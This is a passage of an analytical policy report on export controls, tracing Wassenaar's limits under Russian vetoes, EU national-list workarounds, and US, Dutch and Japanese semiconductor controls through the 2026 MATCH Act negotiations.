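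The State Department defended the arrangement at a Senate hearing in April 2000. In *Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls*, Holum argued that Wassenaar could not be another COCOM because the countries COCOM had targeted were now members, trading partners and in some cases treaty allies. America's former COCOM partners also opposed any similar regime that did not directly concern weapons of mass destruction. USIA (2000), a US government news service, quoted the blunter remark about recovering the veto: "our allies simply would not agree to it". It also reported that William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told the same committee to forget about reviving COCOM.

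Russia's membership is a good reason for having no veto over sales. Under COCOM's rule, Russia and the United States could have blocked each other's exports, which neither government was likely to accept. Russia's membership does not explain why the old members kept no smaller committee alongside Wassenaar, but the allies' opposition does, and that opposition is consistent with what many European officials had told the National Academies in 1990.

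Neither argument justifies the lack of a rule on consultation before a sale. Holum said the United States still wanted, among other things, some form of no-undercut provision for dual-use items. Russia belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, which both have such a practice, so its presence in Wassenaar did not make one impossible. But adding one required consensus, so any member could block it.

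Holum also claimed some successes. Members had stated publicly in December 1996 that they did not send arms or ammunition to Afghanistan. They broadly agreed that Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea were causes for serious concern, and had discussed Sudan and Kosovo. Holum led the American delegation and had reason to present its work favourably, but he did not name a sale that a member had abandoned because of Wassenaar. Outsiders would struggle to find one because the exchanges were confidential.

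In 2001 Kenneth Juster, the under secretary in charge of American export controls, told a reporter he was exploring arrangements among a few key countries for selected technologies. After the September 11 attacks, the United States turned much of its attention to terrorist groups, and Casey notes that Wassenaar received less criticism in Congress until well into the 2010s.

### Russia and the common lists since 2022

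Russia's membership became a much larger problem in 2022, when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another Wassenaar member. The arrangement may not target a state, so the other governments had to restrict trade with Russia outside it. Casey counts 37 countries that committed to export controls on Russia and Belarus similar to America's, in return for exemption from some US licence requirements. The EU stopped exporters from using its general licences for sales to Russia, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*.

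Russia meanwhile kept its veto over the common lists. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told an export control forum in 2025 that the Union was moving away from its traditional reliance on international consensus. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* attributes this shift to Russia's use of its veto since the invasion to block updates to the Wassenaar list. The founding text contains no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia could presumably block its own removal because every decision needs consensus.

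Deliberations are confidential, so the public cannot check which government blocked which proposal. CSIS estimates that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances, so Russia is not the only cause of delay.

Members can evidently still agree on technical maintenance of the lists. At their plenary in December 2025, they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no new controls on quantum computers, advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. Members were due to meet again in December 2026, for the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary.

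### National lists and the EU's way round the veto

A government can still control its own exports after a Russian veto, so several governments put new technologies on national lists. Spain added quantum computing and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in May 2023, according to Rogowsky, a professor of trade and diplomacy. The Netherlands and France added quantum controls in 2024. Hogan Lovells also names Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, which brings the total to seven EU states.

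This created a familiar problem in the EU's single market. If Spain requires a licence to export a quantum computer and Portugal does not, a buyer can try to buy one in Portugal instead. EU law partly addresses this. Member states notify their national lists to the Commission, which publishes them, most recently in a compilation in July 2026. Other member states can then require licences for items on those lists, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. But Portugal could do so only if its officials knew of the sale and informed the exporter that the particular goods might serve a use that threatened public security or human rights.

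A common EU list avoids this problem, but Rogowsky points out that the Commission can update it largely only to reflect what the international regimes have agreed. The Commission got round this limit in its 2025 update by using a provision that lets it amend the list in line with member states' international "obligations and commitments" (European Commission, 2025). According to ChemRadar's *Update to the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items*, EU states had unanimously endorsed a set of new control commitments under Wassenaar on 23 May that year. A later European Commission report describes commitments by these states, as Wassenaar members, to control additional items uniformly. The new controls were therefore based on a promise by some Wassenaar members, and the plenary did not have to adopt them. Rogowsky describes some of the chipmaking items as additions by international consensus, but the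 Commission's wording and the Russian vetoes suggest otherwise.

Crowell & Moring's *European Commission revises dual-use list* reports that the update came into force on 15 November 2025. The update covered quantum computers and their cooling systems. For chipmaking, it added lithography and etching equipment, machines that deposit material one atomic layer at a time, and scanning electron microscopes. It also added some programmable chips.

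A second update followed in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was adding certain advanced computing chips, including some with one or more digital processing units, and equipment for inspecting extreme ultraviolet lithography masks. The changes took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). Exports of the listed chips from anywhere in the EU now require authorisation, but each national authority still decides on its own licences.

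The EU's method avoids a Russian veto, but it isn't much faster than Wassenaar. Two and a half years passed between Spain's quantum controls and the EU-wide ones, while Wassenaar might take three. The method also depended on unanimity among EU governments, so one member state that sold the technology and wanted to keep selling it could have refused to make the commitment.

### SIPRI's assessment in 2026

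In June 2026 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, called Russia's vetoes arguably the most significant challenge facing the regimes, but advised governments to repair the existing bodies. Wassenaar had failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, but its members had used it to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing that governments later adopted nationally and through the EU.

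That is a real contribution if the technical discussions helped governments write matching rules. Differences between national lists can leave exporters unsure whether a product needs a licence, or let a buyer purchase from the country with the narrowest definition. The EU states' promise to control the new items uniformly suggests they saw this risk.

SIPRI also took the failure of rival proposals to gain support as a sign that the regimes still play a unique role. This is weaker evidence, since the proposals may have failed because governments disagree about what a new arrangement should do, or because they can already coordinate in smaller groups.

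The United States has meanwhile become less involved. SIPRI cites reports that in March 2025 the Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed" staff contact with foreign governments. The arrangement relies on exchanging information and has little else to offer if officials from a leading supplier do not attend.

SIPRI's boldest suggestion is that members review what it calls China's pending applications to Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, in the hope of bringing China's export controls closer to the common standards. It is unclear whether China has a pending Wassenaar application. A diplomatic source in Vienna told The Star (*Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2026) that China had never applied, and the chair's statement for 2025 refers to current applications without naming the countries.

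The Star's report says that the common list becomes less relevant as China makes more of the goods on it, but that the United States and Japan may strongly oppose admitting China. Membership would also give China a veto over new entries, including any for the chips and chipmaking equipment that the United States most wants to keep from it.

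## Chip controls from 2018 to January 2025: consultation in small groups

The Wassenaar list already covered extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines when a Chinese company ordered one from ASML. The sale therefore needed a licence from the Dutch government, which agreed to it in 2018. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020, describes how American officials tried to reverse that decision.

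They first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The United States could require a licence for many high-tech goods shipped from other countries to China if American components made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited the ASML machine but, according to one of Reuters' sources, found that its American content was below 25%.

American officials then tried to persuade the Dutch in at least four rounds of talks, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House and received an intelligence report on what might happen if China obtained the technology. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and ASML did not ship the $150 million machine.

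Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the Dutch government would not discuss the case. But an internal Dutch defence ministry memo from October 2020 supports the account. The CSIS survey *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) quotes the memo's description of "an emphatic appeal" by the United States against EUV exports to China. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) instead attributes the outcome to American rules from 2019, but according to Reuters the audit had left Washington without a rule it could use. The Americans argued about one sale, and the Dutch government made the decision. A Dutch spokeswoman said her government had sovereign discretion over such licences.

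In 2019 the United States restricted American sales to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, but Huawei kept ordering chips from foreign factories that used American equipment. BIS responded in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to those chips, and TSMC officially stopped supplying Huawei. Casey points out that the United States did not have to wait for Taiwan, South Korea or Japan to adopt controls, or even ask them to endorse its own. Some allied governments resented this, but others, according to the former Commerce official Kevin Wolf, privately welcomed a restriction that they lacked the legal power or political will to impose.

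### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It had consulted its main allies but acted without their agreement. The equipment rules applied to factories making any of three products:

- logic chips, which do calculations, at 16 nanometres or below (a smaller number means a more advanced process)
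- short-term memory chips at 18 nanometres or below
- long-term memory chips with at least 128 layers

Eleven types of machine useful only for such chips needed a licence for any factory in China. Other chipmaking equipment needed one only if the factory made chips beyond these limits. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC could therefore still buy general-purpose American machines for its 28-nanometre factories, but not for its 14-nanometre ones.

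BIS presumed it would refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories. It judged applications for foreign-owned factories in China case by case, and soon gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year permissions to keep equipping their factories there. The rules also required Americans to get a licence before helping China make advanced chips, even if no American goods were involved.

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written in early 2023, gives two reasons why the United States imposed controls before its allies did. Chinese companies expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so waiting would have let them buy more. The United States also wanted to show its allies that it would not ask them to bear losses it would not accept itself.

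The danger was that Japanese and Dutch companies would replace the American suppliers in China. CSIS thought China would need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Japanese or Dutch help. These companies had not found it worth spending billions on research to compete with American toolmakers, but a Chinese market without American competitors might have changed that. They could then have challenged American companies in other markets too.

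In the earlier example of two suppliers, a country that holds back first does well only if the other then prefers to hold back too, which requires the harm from a sale to exceed everything a lone seller could earn. The United States did not know whether Japan and the Netherlands saw the harm as that large. It had some time to convince them, because their companies would have had to develop the missing machines before selling them.

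### The understanding of January 2023

In late January 2023, Dutch and Japanese officials came to Washington for talks led by President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. The Diplomat (2023) reported that a White House spokesman confirmed the talks but would not say whether there was a deal on chips. Within days, an American official acknowledged a deal. In September, Casey noted that neither Japan nor the Netherlands had explicitly acknowledged coordinating with the United States.

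Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because some details were still open. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed that Japan and the Netherlands would keep their companies from selling China the types of equipment that American companies could no longer sell there, and would restrict advanced lithography machines. CSIS inferred the rest from American policy and Dutch law. All three governments kept the terms secret, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely.

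The Netherlands and Japan feared that foreign competitors would take their place if they left the Chinese market, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*. A three-way understanding could reduce that fear among the main toolmaking countries, provided each believed the others would carry it out.

### What each government put into law

The Dutch could not restrict immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines by applying the Wassenaar list more strictly, because the list did not cover them. It covered machines that used light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which included EUV. Immersion DUV, the next most advanced type, uses light of exactly 193 nanometres. A second test, based on the smallest feature a machine could print, also excluded these machines because it did not account for multi-patterning, in which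 a factory prints one layer in several passes to get finer detail.

The Netherlands therefore needed a national measure, and EU law offered two main routes. CSIS expected the Dutch to use a provision on weapons of mass destruction, which would not have required them to notify the European Commission. They instead used the provision for public security and human rights, and notified the Commission. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls on Semiconductor Equipment*, this suggested that the Dutch hoped the controls would be adopted across the EU. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that the Dutch also planned to propose the controls in the multilateral regimes.

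The three sets of equipment controls differed in date and design:

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 October 2022 | 31 March 2023 | 8 March 2023 |
| In force | October 2022 | July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Equipment | 11 types of advanced machine, and any equipment for advanced Chinese factories | 23 types, including lithography, deposition, etching and cleaning machines | The most advanced immersion lithography and deposition machines |
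| Destinations | China | All countries | All countries outside the EU |
| Licence decisions | Presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned factories | Case by case | Case by case |

Neither ally named China. Japan's trade minister said his government did not have "one particular country in mind". The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, described her country's policy as country-neutral. Officials would weigh the product, its use, the buyer and the destination in each case. Both governments thus required licences but could still grant them. ASML needed a licence for its most advanced immersion machines, but said in *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it did not expect a material effect, partly because of the licensing policy it expected from the Dutch government.

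The allied controls were also narrower than the American ones. Wolf told the Senate in February 2023 that Japan and the Netherlands would not restrict their citizens from supporting advanced chipmaking in China, create anything like the Entity List, or specifically control goods used to make chipmaking equipment there. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore still sell items and services that their American competitors could not.

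Japan and the Netherlands later extended their control lists. In September 2024 Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for making the newest type of transistor, and in January 2025 it proposed adding 21 more items. The Netherlands extended its licence requirement to more immersion machines from 7 September 2024 (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). In January 2025 the Dutch government announced controls on some measuring and testing equipment, which took effect that April.

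### Chinese purchases before the allied rules

Japan's controls took effect about nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after. China bought heavily in the meantime. A Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which Allen and Goldston cite, found that imports of chipmaking equipment rose 72%, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

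Allen and Goldston blame the delay for this stockpiling. The delay surely contributed, since buyers knew in March that controls were coming and had months to act, but it cannot explain all of the extra $2.1 billion. The figures cover all chipmaking equipment, including machines that neither ally ever restricted, and most Chinese factories made older kinds of chip. Chinese companies might have bought many of these machines anyway. In the first three quarters of 2024, when Japan's controls were fully in force, about half of Japan's equipment sales still went to China.

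The comparison could also understate the stockpiling. Chinese companies were already buying ahead of the controls in 2022, so that year's figure may also have been unusually high. A better test would compare purchases of the newly controlled machines with purchases of similar uncontrolled ones, before and after each rule took effect.

Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* also blames the delay, especially for China's purchases of older immersion machines, which Chinese companies have used with multi-patterning to make more advanced chips. But it notes that the Dutch did not require licences for these models until September 2024. A Chinese company that missed the September 2023 deadline could still have bought one in October 2023. The scope of the controls therefore mattered more for these machines than their start date.

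The United States could have avoided the gap by waiting until all three governments were ready, but American companies would then have kept selling for those eleven months too. Going first limited Chinese purchases of American machines but gave Chinese buyers warning and a chance to stock up on Japanese and Dutch ones. A common starting date with little public warning would have avoided both problems, but the allies would have had to agree beforehand.

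### The coalition against Russia

The allies moved much faster against Russia. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States required a licence to send Russia or Belarus anything on its main control list, and adopted a policy of refusing applications. It used the foreign direct product rule to extend the licence requirement to goods made abroad with controlled American technology, but exempted countries that committed to substantially similar controls under their own laws. Shortly afterwards, 37 countries did so and kept control of their own licensing for those goods.

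The United States and the EU also restricted many other goods without explicitly coordinating or using the rule to force agreement. Casey cites a September 2022 study of all the product categories that at least one of them had restricted. Both had restricted about half, the EU alone about 31% and the United States alone about 19%. Over the following year they worked to bring their lists closer together. The comparison suggests that the exemption encouraged matching rules, although counting categories doesn't measure how important each product was.

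The war was probably a stronger motive than the exemption. South Korea did not join the sanctions on Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, but it did join sanctions in March 2022. The EU could also use sanctions, which can target a single country if every member state agrees, while its export controls normally do not. None of this applied to China. In 2022 about 60% of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers there, though this includes companies such as Apple that assemble products in China.

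### Exemptions for chipmaking countries

The United States tried the same inducement with chip technology in 2024. That September it began requiring licences to export quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and several other technologies to almost every country. It also created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls, which let American companies ship listed machines there without applying to BIS. The Dutch announced their extended lithography controls in the same week, which suggests that the governments had coordinated their timing.

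The United States made a stronger threat on 2 December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment that contained any American chip. It counted chips made with American machines as American, so in Allen and Goldston's view practically every chip in the world qualified. Foreign toolmakers needed a US licence for sales that their own governments might allow. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt because they already had similar controls.

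South Korea was not exempt, because American officials decided that it lacked equivalent controls. The rules restricted sales of its chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory to China, even directly from South Korea, though it could earn an exemption later. The 2019 audit of ASML's machine had checked whether American parts made up a quarter of its value, but five years later a single chip was enough to bring a machine under American controls.

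An exemption lets an ally's government decide which exports to restrict, but it does not make up for lost sales. A government that refuses to adopt its own controls leaves its companies subject to American ones, so it gives up some control over its trade and may lose the business anyway. Adopting its own controls, however, exposes it more directly to Chinese retaliation. Casey notes that a government may find it convenient to let the United States impose a restriction and deny any part in it.

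### The AI Diffusion Rule

The December rules covered what China could buy to make chips. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. The rule sorted countries into three groups, as Rogowsky describes. Eighteen partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, were largely exempt from the requirement. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of refusal. Most countries were in the third group, whose restrictions fell between those of the other two.

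According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), each country in the middle group could import chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million from 2025 to 2027. US chip thresholds use the same measure. The limit was equivalent to about 158,000 Nvidia A100s, which score 4,992 each. A country whose government gave suitable security assurances could import up to twice as much.

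The rule also limited where cloud companies could place their AI computing power. A company based in one of the 18 partner countries could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but it could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside the listed countries and no more than 7% in any one unlisted country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

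For the first time, the United States also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. The rule covered the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless those weights were public. It used the foreign direct product rule to cover some weights produced abroad on American chips. The United States would probably refuse licences for companies based outside the listed countries.

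Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the partners. The other 17, including Poland and Portugal, faced limits on chips, even though chips could move freely among EU states once inside the single market. Two European Commission vice-presidents protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk".

The rule was an American plan for distributing chips, and partners had not agreed on it among themselves. A government could improve its own allocation by giving assurances to Washington, but it had no vote on other countries' allocations. The chip limits never became binding, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. Rogowsky dates the rule's replacement to July, when the administration published a plan to promote exports of American AI technology to allies.

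### What allied law permitted

If allies lacked the legal power to match American controls, diplomatic pressure could achieve little until they changed their laws. Allen and Goldston examined this in March 2025, using official documents and conversations with officials:

| Government | Controls on items outside the international lists | Controls on named buyers |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Could not impose uniform chip controls, but let member states act on grounds of public security or human rights | None except through sanctions |
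| Netherlands | Had used this power several times for chipmaking equipment | None except through EU sanctions |
| Germany | Had 20 such dual-use items on its national list | None except through EU sanctions |
| Japan | Could act to maintain international peace and security, and had done so | A list for weapons of mass destruction, with a military list planned |
| South Korea | Could probably act since a change of law in August 2024, but had not done so for advanced chip technology | A list based on UN sanctions |
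| Taiwan | Restricted 12 categories of chipmaking equipment for China | Its own list |

The EU entry describes the position before the common-list updates of 2025 and 2026.

By 2025 all of these governments apart from the EU itself could probably have required licences for AI chips and chipmaking equipment, so a lack of legal power does not explain why most of them had not imposed controls. Germany, for example, added equipment for inspecting and etching silicon wafers to its control list in July 2024, and officials told CSIS that they did this to align with the United States. Germany also had the authority to block shipments to China of optical components from Carl Zeiss, which supplies parts for ASML's EUV machines, but Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that it was reluctant to do so.

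South Korea is a less clear case. Its law used to tie the control list to the international regimes. A 2024 amendment added "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could cover arrangements among a few countries. South Korea had held this new power for less than four months when the December rules denied it an exemption.

The legal gaps were larger for activity after a sale or outside a country's borders. No ally restricted its citizens from helping China make advanced chips on the grounds the United States used, and none had a foreign direct product rule. After Japan began requiring individual licences in 2019 for three groups of chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea, Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a later World Bank analysis. Because Japan had no such rule, the move was legal, and it defeated much of the purpose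 of the licensing requirement.

Better laws would not have solved every problem. In October 2024 investigators found TSMC components in a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC had officially stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier and the American rule already applied. Reporting in The Wire China indicated that TSMC had made chips for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. As with the Silicon Graphics sale to Chelyabinsk-70, the authorities depended on a supplier knowing who its customer really was.

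### Who decided on each sale

None of the published arrangements let one government veto another's licences. A Dutch exporter applies to Dutch Customs, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023). In Japan, the trade ministry decides on licences. It also cooperates with BIS on export controls through a US-Japan partnership, according to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023).

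American officials kept lobbying the Dutch after the January 2023 understanding. In April 2024, Fortune reported, the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had already sold to China. In January 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said in Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard". This looks more like persuasion than the use of an agreed veto. However, the terms of the understanding are still secret, so it may have included a promise to consult on particular sales. The Dutch could also have agreed to refuse most Chinese applications without telling the public, since they do not have to publish such a change in licensing policy.

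The United States could block some foreign sales under its own law. After December 2024, a South Korean company might need an American licence to sell a machine to a Chinese factory, and BIS could refuse the licence even if the South Korean government approved the sale. South Korea had no such power over American companies. COCOM had let every member object to American sales, although members rarely did.

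The United States exempted Japan and the Netherlands from this licence requirement in return for similar controls, but it did not require the two governments to reach the same decision as BIS on each application. The Dutch government could therefore, in principle, license a machine that BIS would have refused and still keep its exemption.

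## Chip controls in 2025 and 2026: bargaining, the MATCH Act and allied resistance

The Trump administration bargained directly with China over chip controls and did not replace the Diffusion Rule with another plan for dividing chips among countries. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits on sales to China. In July it said it would grant the licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to an agreement with China on rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China.

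That autumn the administration agreed to suspend a wider rule in exchange for a Chinese concession. On 29 September BIS had extended the Entity List's licence requirements to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. China then announced broad new controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, each government suspended its measure for a year.

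Such bargaining makes it riskier for an ally to match American controls. Suppose Japan restricts exports of a machine because the United States has done so, and Japanese toolmakers give up their Chinese orders. If the United States later lifts its own restriction in exchange for rare earths, American companies can take those orders, and Japan has angered China for nothing. In the earlier example of two suppliers, a country sells if it expects the other to sell, even if it would prefer to hold back.

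### H200 licences for China

In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. He wrote that he had told Xi, who had responded positively. He did not mention consulting allies, although TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and much of the world's high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea.

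BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. It had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but it now considers applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation includes chips well above both limits for case-by-case review.

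The rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China. The total performance of a product's shipments to China may not exceed half of what the company ships to American customers, and the exporter must certify that the sales will not cause a shortage for American buyers. These last two conditions protect American customers but not Japanese or Dutch data-centre operators waiting for the same chips.

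*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the policy was still in place in early December 2026. The United States could adopt it alone, whereas under COCOM it would have needed the other members' consent.

In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on Chinese-owned companies outside China. Since October 2023 the United States has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore fall under American restrictions on China. BIS decides whether to grant the licence, and the government of the country where the chips will run has no formal part in the decision.

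### Pax Silica

The administration's main initiative with allies over the same period was Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its founding declaration with the United States. The Netherlands attended the opening summit but did not sign there.

The declaration covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its signatories promise to cooperate on investment, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and protect sensitive technology. This last promise could lead to talks about export controls, but the declaration has no common control list, no duty to report refused licences and no procedure for discussing an application. Its licensing commitments are weaker than those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has a control list and denial notifications.

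### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of Congress wanted stricter controls than the administration was seeking, and they wanted allies to adopt them by a deadline. Their bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (MATCH Act), deals with chipmaking equipment. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the first text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties.

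The April bill defines the equipment it covers by a test of foreign availability. A machine or component qualifies if no country of concern, such as China or Russia, makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Some items count automatically:

- all equipment that already needs a licence for any destination in a country of concern
- all immersion deep ultraviolet lithography machines, however accurately they align one layer of a chip with the next
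- tools for making the vertical connections in stacked chips
- equipment for etching at very low temperatures and for depositing cobalt

Everything in three entries of the American control list also counts unless officials decide otherwise.

The bill would ban shipments of the covered equipment to anywhere in China except existing foreign-owned factories. A second ban would stop particular Chinese facilities from receiving anything over which the United States can claim jurisdiction, including foreign products with any American content. These facilities include every factory that makes advanced chips, again except existing foreign-owned ones, and any facility that has ever belonged to certain companies, among them Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong.

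The second ban would also stop SMIC from buying the general-purpose American machines that the October 2022 rules still allowed for its older 28-nanometre factories.

The bill also covers servicing, which it defines to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. A Chinese factory can keep a lithography machine it already owns, but the machine will become harder to use if the manufacturer stops maintaining it. A ban on servicing can therefore reduce the value of machines already sold, which a ban on new exports cannot do.

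If the President had signed the April bill on 1 January 2027, it would have worked as follows:

1. By 2 March, 60 days later, BIS and the State Department would give Congress a list of the covered equipment and facilities.
2. They would meanwhile be negotiating with every "allied supplier country", meaning any country that makes covered equipment and is not a country of concern. They would brief Congress on the talks by 1 April.
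3. By 31 May, the 150th day, they would apply the bans to American companies. They would also certify that all the allied suppliers had adopted equivalent controls, or list those that had not.
4. For countries on that list, the United States would extend its own controls to their exports and to servicing by their companies.
5. If a listed country later adopted the controls, the United States could lift its own. If that country then weakened them, Washington would have to reimpose its controls within 60 days.

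Officials could postpone the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies were taking verifiable steps to comply. The act would expire after five years.

The United States could extend its controls to a foreign machine in two ways. It could claim jurisdiction over the finished machine under the foreign direct product rule, or it could deny American components to any toolmaker that put them in machines for China. ASML, for example, makes light sources for its lithography machines in California. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States could fine a company that defied the rules, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

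### Three drafts from April

The U.S. Senate's version of the April House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), followed on 13 April. Its sponsors were two Republicans, Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch, and two Democrats, Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. A week later Baumgartner prepared the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which would replace the text of his own bill.

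| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Policy on licences for covered equipment | Refusal | Refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| When US controls extend to an ally | The ally has not adopted equivalent controls | The ally has not adopted them, diplomacy has failed, and further delay would materially harm US security | The ally has not adopted equivalent controls |

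The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement as the best and most sustainable path and directs officials to consider positive incentives. It also gives the administration more discretion over extending American controls, because officials would have to certify that they had exhausted the available diplomatic channels with each country. If they believed that talks with the Netherlands might still succeed, they could not honestly certify this, and without the certification the bill does not order them to act against Dutch companies.

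The substitute gives allies more time but sets stricter terms for how they handle licence applications. Under the first House bill, Washington would reimpose its controls if an ally weakened its rules or its policy of refusal. The substitute adds that an ally can weaken a control through its "licensing administration policies or practices". The Dutch government could therefore lose its exemption if it kept the required rule but regularly approved exceptions. The exemption it has had since December 2024 has not depended on individual decisions in this way.

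None of the drafts creates joint licence review. The Dutch government would still decide on ASML's licence applications, but a policy of refusal would leave it little to decide, and the United States would judge afterwards whether its decisions had been strict enough. Allies would get no equivalent right to examine American licences, including those for the H200.

A June amendment by Baumgartner would involve allies earlier. It directs officials to identify the key equipment and factories "in consultation with" partners and allies (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whereas in the April drafts American officials drew up that list themselves. The Netherlands could then argue that a particular machine should stay off the list, but Washington would still decide.

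Japan took nine months to follow the American rules of October 2022, and the Netherlands took eleven. Neither would have met the 150-day deadline, or even the 240 days that the first House bill allows with its full extension. The substitute's maximum of 300 days would have been enough for Japan but not for the Netherlands. The allies have since built up the laws and lists they need, so they might now move faster. A longer deadline gives Chinese factories more time to stockpile, as they did in 2023, and all three drafts require officials who grant an extension to report what they have done to prevent this.

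### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By July its supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two measures on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

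The defence bill is an attractive place to put chip measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three chip measures. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

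On the morning of 8 December, a delay to the MATCH Act still looked possible. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the act too broad and thought it might have to wait until the next year. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the negotiated text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which included the MATCH Act.

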